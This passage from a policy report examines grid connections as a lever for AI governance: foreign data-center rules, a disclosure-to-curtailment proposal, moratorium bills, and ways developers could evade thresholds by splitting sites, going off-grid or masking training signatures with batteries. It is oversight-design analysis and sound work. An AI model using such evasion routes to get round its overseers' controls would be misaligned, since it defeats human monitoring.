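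The duty should cost most new data centers little, because their designers can choose suitable power supplies and protection settings from the start. Older sites may have to replace equipment. Checking compliance may be harder. If developers' equipment models are as unreliable as they have been in Texas, PJM will need engineers who can tell whether a data center would stay connected.

### Four places that ration or sort access

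Ireland, Singapore, Québec and Britain go further than US federal regulators in deciding which data centers get power.

| Place | What applicants disclose | Who checks | What officials can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Location, generation or storage, and renewable supply | Grid companies, under the regulator's policy | A connection that lacks matching generation or that the local grid cannot support |
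| Singapore | Efficiency, energy sources and economic benefits | Two government agencies | Any proposal that loses the competition |
| Québec | Power needed, and whether it is for blockchain computing | Hydro-Québec, and the energy minister for large requests | Unapproved blockchain use, and any request of 5 megawatts or more |
| Britain | Land rights and progress toward planning permission | The national system operator and network companies | A firm date and place in the queue |

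**Ireland.** Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 14 percent in 2021. In 2021 the energy regulator told the grid companies to favor data centers that were outside areas where the grid was constrained, brought their own generation, and could cut their demand. The transmission company, EirGrid, then signaled that it was unlikely to accept new data centers around Dublin until about 2028.

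The regulator replaced that approach in December 2025. A new data center must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the power it requests, and this capacity must take part in the wholesale market. After about six years, the data center must also match at least 80 percent of its yearly use with additional renewable power from Ireland. It must report its renewable use and emissions every year.

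A 100-megawatt data center running at 70 percent of capacity needs 100 megawatts of generators or batteries, plus about 490 gigawatt-hours of renewable power a year. Roughly 190 megawatts of onshore wind would produce that much at a typical 30 percent of capacity. At the IEA's turbine prices, the generators would add perhaps 3 to 6 percent to the cost of an AI data center. Finding new wind farms that can get permits and grid connections may be harder than paying for them.

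The earlier restrictions discouraged new projects near Dublin. In 2024 the local council refused permission for another Google data center there, citing a lack of grid capacity and on-site renewable power. But conditions on new connections can take years to slow growth. Data centers' share of Irish electricity kept rising because companies with older agreements were still filling the capacity they had secured.

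Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when land and low-carbon power were running short. It resumed approvals through a competition that opened in 2022, and in 2023 it provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts to four winners from more than 20 proposals: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. In December 2025 it launched a second competition, for at least 200 megawatts. This time the government asked that at least half the power come from approved green sources and that total power use be no more than 1.25 times what the computing equipment draws.

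Because Singapore sets the amount in advance, a project can meet every technical standard and still not get a place. Officials also weigh what each project would do for the economy, so they have far more discretion than a US utility. 200 megawatts would run only about 88,000 Blackwell chips, a sixth of what the Abilene campus could hold. Much of the investment went instead to Johor, across the border in southern Malaysia, which had few large data centers in 2021 and became one of Southeast Asia's main markets within a few years. Cheaper land and power helped, but Singapore's pause was probably an important reason.

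**Québec.** Cryptocurrency miners flooded the provincial utility, Hydro-Québec, with requests in 2017 and 2018. The energy regulator responded by making "cryptographic use applied to blockchain" a separate class of electricity use. Miners could compete for a limited amount of power and had to accept cuts of up to 300 hours a year, mainly in winter, when electric heating pushes demand to its peak.

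This class depends on what the computers do, so customers have an incentive to describe a mine as an ordinary data center. To discourage this, the regulator approved a penalty price for unauthorized use. It was set at 15 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour in 2018, about three times what large industrial customers paid. A 20-megawatt mine that ran all year without permission would have owed about C$17.5 million extra. Relative to likely profits, that is a much stronger deterrent than the hourly fine in the PJM example.

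Demand from miners turned out weaker than the early rush suggested, probably partly because cryptocurrency prices fell. By late 2022, about 270 of the 668 megawatts set aside for them remained unassigned, and Hydro-Québec asked to suspend assignment of the rest so it could use the power elsewhere. A 2023 law then removed the utility's automatic duty to serve new requests of 5 megawatts or more. The minister now chooses among these requests, considering the grid's capacity and each project's economic, social and environmental effects. In the first round, 11 industrial projects received 956 megawatts, a small part of what companies had requested.

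**Britain.** The British queue for grid connections had grown to more than 700 gigawatts, most of it power plants and batteries. Under reforms approved in April 2025, projects that can show they are ready and that fit national energy plans move ahead of earlier applicants that don't meet those conditions. In December 2025 the system operator gave priority to 283 gigawatts of generation and storage.

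The reform screened data centers less strictly, requiring them to show that they were ready but applying the limits based on national energy plans only to generation and storage. Connection requests from large customers rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025, which led the energy regulator, Ofgem, to consider stricter rules for those customers.

Britain also gives AI sites a form of priority. The government has named several AI Growth Zones, each meant to have access to at least 500 megawatts. In November 2025 it announced plans to reserve grid capacity for them and offer cheaper electricity in areas with surplus power, such as Scotland. Ministers choose the zones mainly for their available power, available land and expected economic benefits. It is too soon to tell whether the priority will bring in new investment or mostly move projects from one part of Britain to another.

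### Treating similar customers alike

US utilities generally have a duty to serve customers in their territory on reasonable terms, and they may not discriminate unduly among them. They can treat customers differently when the customers differ in a way that bears on the service, such as size, cost, financial risk or effect on the grid. For example, a factory pays a different rate from a household because it costs less per unit to serve.

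Data centers can be a separate class on those grounds. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved terms that require new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Technology companies had objected to being singled out. After the decision, AEP Ohio reported that its data center requests had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the lost requests were probably speculative, so the fall in actual investment was likely much smaller.

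A utility can sometimes also consider a customer's type of business. In 2018 a public utility in Grant County, Washington, set higher rates for cryptocurrency miners and other "evolving industries". Miners sued, arguing that the rates were discriminatory. A federal court sided with the utility in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the decision the next year. The utility was still acting on an ordinary concern for utilities, though, which was that a volatile industry might ask for costly equipment and then leave.

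Suppose two AI data centers each need 300 megawatts, have equally good credit and respond to grid faults in the same way. One trains a frontier model and the other runs a company's customer service. Under ordinary US rules, a utility would have trouble justifying a slower connection or a higher price for the first. It could require ride-through equipment, a deposit or limits on demand, but only if it required them of both. Québec could choose between them only because its legislature had given a minister that power.

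## Proposals to use grid access to govern AI

Governments that want to influence how companies develop AI have mostly used controls on chips. Some AI safety researchers and lawmakers also propose attaching AI safety conditions to grid connections or halting data center construction until Congress passes AI laws. Such rules could give officials early notice of very large data centers and a strong threat to use against their owners. They would do little about AI progress that comes from better software, and they would have to be combined with chip controls to stop companies from moving abroad.

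### Why regulators look at compute

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods that someone has to make, ship and power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes compute an especially effective point of control. They name four properties:

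- **Detectability.** Training the most advanced models often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that draws a lot of power.
- **Excludability.** Governments and sellers can keep chips away from particular users.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can measure compute, and companies can report it.
- **Concentrated supply.** A few companies dominate key steps in designing and making AI chips.

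These properties make it easier to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer resources toward some projects, and to enforce rules. US limits on chip exports to China rely heavily on the concentrated supply of chips. Electricity shares some of these properties, but its supply is not concentrated.

| Property | AI chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Chips are small and easy to smuggle, but a large cluster is hard to hide | A gigawatt site needs a substation, major lines and huge cooling equipment; a 20-megawatt site can pass for a factory |
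| Excludable | Sellers can refuse a buyer | Utilities can refuse or disconnect a customer, who may then generate power on site |
| Quantifiable | Number of chips times their speed | Meters are very accurate but measure energy, not computing |
| Concentrated supply | One company makes the most advanced lithography machines | The United States alone has about 3,000 utilities |

Since early 2024, electricity has become more useful for detecting AI development but less useful for excluding anyone from it. The largest known AI clusters drew tens of megawatts at that time, while the Abilene campus will draw 1.2 gigawatts. Developers also have to apply for grid connections years ahead and give grid operators much more information than before. But many developers now plan their own gas plants, which a utility cannot switch off.

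A meter reading sets an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. If a Blackwell chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and needs 2.26 kilowatts, a 20-megawatt site could run about 8,850 of them. It would take about 131 days to perform 10^26 operations, the level of training compute at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts to apply. A 1-gigawatt site would take less than three days.

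Sites below a threshold fixed in megawatts can do more computing each year as chips improve. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. After five years at that rate, the 20-megawatt site would do 5.4 times as much computing and reach 10^26 operations in about 24 days.

### From disclosure to emergency cuts

A 2026 proposal from the AI safety community would use grid connections to govern AI in five steps. It outlines possible policies but is not a draft law, and it would supplement rules on chips and models.

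1. **Disclosure.** Anyone requesting a very large connection would say who owns the site, who will use its chips, whether it will train or run frontier models, and what backup power it has.
2. **Verification.** Auditors and a specialized agency would check those answers, the site's security and its ability to shut down.
3. **Conditional access.** Sites that pass could get more power, an earlier connection or firm service. Sites that fail could get less or none.
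4. **Monitoring.** Owners would report major changes, such as new chips, new customers or a much more capable model.
5. **Emergency curtailment.** Officials could order a site to cut its power if they had good evidence that it was enabling serious harm.

Each step has a precedent outside AI safety. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. Québec asks whether a customer will mine cryptocurrency. In many places, a utility will not turn on power to a new building until an electrical inspector approves the wiring, so utilities already rely on safety judgments made by others. Kazakhstan's grid company cut off cryptocurrency miners during a power shortage in January 2022.

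Most of the benefit would probably come from disclosure of which sites run frontier models. Without it, officials in an emergency would have to identify those sites before they could decide whose power to cut.

### A 1-gigawatt request

Suppose a developer asks an Ohio utility for 1 gigawatt starting in 2031, enough for about 440,000 Blackwell chips. Under the five steps, the work might divide like this:

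| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The utility asks | The developer names the owner and main computing customers, and passes sensitive details directly to a federal AI agency |
| Review | The AI agency checks | Auditors compare the answers with chip orders, customer contracts and security plans |
| Energization | The utility refuses if the agency has not issued a certificate | The site gets no power, or only non-firm service |
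| Operation | The utility meters the site and the agency inspects it | The owner explains any demand or equipment beyond what it declared |
| Emergency | The agency gives the order and the grid operator carries it out | The site lowers its demand to an agreed minimum |

The timing makes some of the disclosure much less useful. A company applying in 2026 can say who will own the site, but it can't know which models it will train there in 2031. The agency would have to do its main check shortly before the site starts drawing power and update it afterward. An early application still gives officials several years' notice that someone plans a site of this size.

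Refusing to energize a site would be a powerful threat. At typical revenue of $8 million a year per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $670 million for every month of delay. By comparison, PJM's penalty for exceeding a power limit might be a few thousand dollars an hour.

A site with enough generators and 48 hours of diesel could keep computing for two days after an emergency order cut off its utility power. The law would therefore have to let officials shut down the generators too, and inspectors would have to test beforehand that the shutdown worked.

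Under current US law, nobody in this example clearly has the power to refuse the connection over AI safety. The utility generally has to serve similar customers on similar terms, and FERC leaves retail sales and siting to the states. Ohio could pass its own law, but a developer could then build in Indiana. For a national version, Congress would have to pass a law that created the certificate, named the agency and obliged utilities to require the agency's approval.

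### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a much blunter plan on March 25, 2026. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the Senate that day, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed new laws on AI.

The bill covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It also covers any site that exceeds 20 megawatts and either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid to cool its hardware directly. A rack of 72 current AI chips draws about 130 kilowatts, so almost any large new AI site would qualify. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus on paper.

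Before the pause could end, Congress would have to pass laws that did all of the following:

- Require the federal government to approve AI products before their release.
- Prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public.
- Keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, give affected communities a veto, ban subsidies and require union jobs.
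- State expressly that the moratorium is over.

The bill uses electricity to determine which sites it covers, but it restricts construction, so a company could not escape it by generating its own power. That is an advantage over rules tied to the grid. But existing data centers could keep training new models. The bill also doesn't define an upgrade, so regulators or courts would have to decide whether replacing old chips counts as one.

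The Energy Department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to enforce the pause. It would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and finances. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the models a site trains. That omission is surprising for AI safety, because those facts would help officials judge which sites pose the greatest risk.

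The bill has little chance of passing soon. Daly's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. The Senate version went to the commerce committee. The House version, introduced on June 24, has nine cosponsors, according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both versions will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless they pass first. The idea does have support from Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, who called for a nationwide moratorium on new data centers, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*.

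### State and local moratoriums

New York has gone furthest among the states. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that on June 4 lawmakers passed a one-year pause on certain permits, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. On July 14, before the bill reached her, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order that pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more.

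Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline. It runs until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). The Rockland County Business Journal expected the governor to veto the legislature's bill, which would cover data centers of 20 megawatts or more. In early December, the bill was on its way to her desk and supporters were urging her to sign it, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026).

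The governor's order exempts some data centers based on their use. MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* lists exemptions for sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including Empire AI, a research computing consortium. So a state can treat two similar data centers differently because of their purpose, which a US utility would find hard to justify. But the exemptions reflect the public value of the work rather than its risk, so a university could train a dangerous model at an exempt site.

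Local restrictions on data centers have spread quickly. More than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Bernie Sanders, 2026), and 12 states were considering their own. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on November 3, the largest such wave on record. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 46 measures that limit data centers and one that favors them. On December 15, voters in Mandan, North Dakota, will decide whether to ban data centers of 25 megawatts or more.

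| Measure | Threshold | Blackwell chips at that power | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium Act and New York legislature's bill | 20 MW | 8,850 | 131 days |
| Mandan ballot measure | 25 MW | 11,060 | 105 days |
| New York governor's order | 50 MW | 22,120 | 52 days |

All three thresholds are low enough to cover a site built for frontier training. They also cover many ordinary cloud data centers, because most local opponents care about electricity bills, water and noise, which don't depend on what the computers are used for.

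A local ban mainly changes where companies build. Singapore's pause, for example, helped push investment into neighboring Malaysia. Bans could slow AI nationally if they covered most of the places with spare power, but they would not give anyone more information about AI models or a way to stop a dangerous one.

### Finding undeclared data centers

Any rule with a threshold gives some companies a reason to hide that they exceed it. For sites on the grid, the simplest check is the utility's billing records. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that Congress sent to President Trump on December 1, would make these records more useful. It would require utilities to report electricity sold to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Another proposal, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would collect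 monthly energy-use data from data centers of 25 megawatts or more, along with their method of on-site generation and a forecast for at least five years.

Satellite images can reveal sites that don't appear in those records. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a large data center needs a lot of visible cooling equipment. If an analyst counts 100 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, the site can probably run up to 200 megawatts of equipment, or less if some units are spares. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the capacity of the largest AI sites. On-site power plants are visible too. In Memphis, opponents of xAI's turbines used aerial thermal images to show that most of them were running.

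Governments could use similar methods to check compliance with an international AI agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, examines ten ways to detect secret AI training or secret data centers, including satellite images, energy monitoring and inspections. Satellite images and energy monitoring need little cooperation from the suspected country, but they are better at finding a data center than at showing what happens inside it.

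Small sites are much harder to find. Suppose a country has 2,000 industrial sites above 20 megawatts, and ten of them hide AI data centers. A screening method that catches 90 percent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag nine real cases and about 100 false ones, so only 8 percent of the flagged sites would be violations. It would still cut inspections from 2,000 to about 109, which could be very useful if inspectors had the right to enter.

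A company could also spread 1 gigawatt over more than 50 distant sites of just under 20 megawatts each. Training one model across them would be slower and would need fast data links, but running copies of a finished model would be fairly easy. This would be easier to detect from chip sales records than from power data, because the company would still have to buy about 440,000 chips.

### Data centers that leave the grid

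The most obvious way for a data center to avoid conditions on a grid connection is to operate without one. The Connecticut General Assembly (2025) lists Nevada, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Texas and Utah among the states that have made it easier for data centers to buy off-grid or behind-the-meter power.

A U.S. Senate bill from Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026* (2026), would go further by exempting new, fully isolated power systems from regulation by FERC and the Energy Department. The Office of Tom Cotton (2026) argues that this would let AI companies grow without raising other customers' bills. An analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that utilities would probably oppose the bill because it threatens their revenue.

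The exemption would end as soon as the system connected to the grid, even for backup, so a data center using such a system would need its own spare generators. The bill exempts only the power system, so Congress could still regulate the AI work inside the data center. Environmental permits would probably still apply.

The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, would require new data centers to get all their energy, including backup, from sources separate from the grid. Existing campuses would have ten years to switch, according to Energy Central's *Senators introduce first bipartisan effort to curb utility bill hikes*. The sponsors want to protect household utility bills, but the act would also remove grid access as a way to influence AI companies.

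Cost limits how many developers would leave the grid voluntarily. At the prices used for Memphis, the extra cost of on-site power equals 9 to 12 percent of a data center's typical revenue. A developer would probably accept safety conditions that cost less than this and consider leaving if they cost more. The long wait for turbines would also keep many developers from leaving quickly.

The best way to close this gap is to apply the same AI rules to any site above a certain size, whatever its source of power. Officials could enforce them through air permits, fuel supply or direct inspections. The grid connection would then be only one of several tools for enforcing an AI law.

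### Moving abroad

Training does not have to happen near customers, so a developer who faces strict conditions in one country can build in another. Daly reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and Democratic Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania agreed.

The Moratorium Act would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, in order to prevent such moves. Since few if any countries meet its conditions on jobs, climate and product approval, the ban would initially cover almost every country, including close allies. It could keep American companies from shipping chips to new sites abroad, but it would also hurt US chip sales and encourage other countries to develop their own chips.

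China would be especially hard to influence through grid access because a shortage of chips limits its AI companies more than a shortage of electricity does. A grid rule works best among countries that agree on similar conditions and control the supply of chips to everyone else.

### What a power meter cannot show

A meter can show that a site is drawing 800 megawatts, but not whether it is training a frontier model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather. Power demand from large training runs does have a recognizable pattern, jumping up and down as thousands of chips compute and then pause at the same time to exchange data.

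Batteries can smooth out such jumps, and PJM's planned limits on sudden changes in demand would encourage owners to install them. The batteries would protect the grid but hide much of the pattern that might reveal training.

Meter readings are more useful for checking what a company has declared. If an owner reports 300 megawatts of equipment and the site draws 900, inspectors have good reason to visit. Inspectors would need computing logs, monitoring built into the hardware or access to the staff to find out what the chips are doing. These methods could expose trade secrets and private data. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of such rules and developing technology to check compliance without exposing private information.

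### Who decides, and who else loses power

Utilities know very little about AI risk, and few would want the job of judging it. They could instead check for a certificate from a specialized agency, as they do with electrical inspections. But that agency would lack the kind of detailed codes electrical inspectors follow, because experts still disagree about how to tell whether a frontier model is safe. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under voluntary agreements, but it would need legal powers and many more staff before it could approve or refuse gigawatt sites.

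Cutting a data center's power could also harm people who have nothing to do with the dangerous model. A large cloud site may run software for hospitals, banks and emergency services. Owners could limit the damage by putting critical work on separate circuits or by arranging for other sites to take it over. Owners of data centers with flexible connections already need to do some of this preparation, since they have to decide in advance which jobs can stop.

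A sudden drop in demand can destabilize the grid, so officials planning a shutdown should lower demand gradually, over minutes, unless the danger requires action within seconds.

Governments could also misuse the power to cut off a company's computing, using a vague safety claim to punish a political opponent, silence a service they dislike or help a competitor. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance and call for legal and procedural safeguards. For emergency cuts, these might include a narrow legal trigger, a time limit of a few days and prompt review by a judge. The safeguards would slow the response, which is acceptable for routine enforcement but could matter a great deal if a model were causing immediate harm.

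### Better software on the same power

AI developers can make substantial progress without new grid connections. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. If that continued through a three-year freeze on new connections, existing data centers could match the performance that about 27 times as much compute would have given at the start. If a shortage of compute for experiments slowed the improvement to twofold a year, the gain would still be eightfold.

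Conditions on new connections would not cover any of this. The five-step proposal partly addresses this by requiring owners to report new models after a site opens, but it would also have to cover sites already running. Regulators could do that through an AI law or by changing the terms of service for all large customers, though owners would likely challenge new conditions on contracts they had already signed.

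The strongest objection to relying on electricity to govern AI is that power rules affect how much compute companies can add, while the most worrying improvement might come from a better training method on chips that have had power for years. Controlling electricity would still limit how many copies of the new model a company could run, which could delay some of the harm.

### Whether faster connections weaken the lever

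Regulators can use grid access to govern AI by offering a faster connection to companies that accept safety conditions, or by refusing power to companies that don't. If connections become faster for everyone, the offer is less valuable, but the threat of refusing power remains about as strong.

For a 1-gigawatt site that takes two years to build, the value of skipping the queue depends on the ordinary wait:

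| Ordinary wait for power | Delay that priority can avoid | Revenue from starting sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 years | $24 billion |
| 3 years | 1 year | $8 billion |
| 2 years or less | None | None |

These figures are revenue before running costs, and they assume that the developer has chips ready and can't generate power on site. While waits are long, even a small chance of moving up the queue could persuade a developer to disclose its customers or install a tested shutdown system. If AI and other reforms cut the wait below the time it takes to build the data center, developers would have little reason to accept such conditions in return for a faster connection.

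Refusing a connection would remain a threat whether the usual wait is one year or five, because a finished data center earns nothing without power. Faster connections could even strengthen the threat, since fewer developers would buy their own turbines.

Faster grid connections would, however, leave less time for checks. FERC has suggested studies of 60 to 90 days for large loads. An AI agency would have to finish its review in that time or it would delay connections. It could reduce the risk of delay by starting its review when the developer applies and making its final decision at energization.

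A voluntary program that offered AI developers faster grid connections in return for oversight would attract the companies with the least to hide. A developer with weak security or a secret customer could decline and wait for an ordinary connection. The program would be a good way to test disclosure forms and shutdown systems, but only mandatory rules would reach the developers that officials most need to know about.

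The new permitting act already combines faster construction with more disclosure. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes it as a major boost for the AI boom. Edwards reports that it would also make large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) celebrated its passage, so the president will probably sign it. Reporting electricity sales is very different from reporting which models a site trains, but Congress could include AI safety in a similar bargain.

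Some leading proposals do not involve electricity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would cover models trained in data centers that already have power. Grid data would do little to help enforce them, because a company that stopped training could use the same chips to serve customers, and its electricity use might hardly change.
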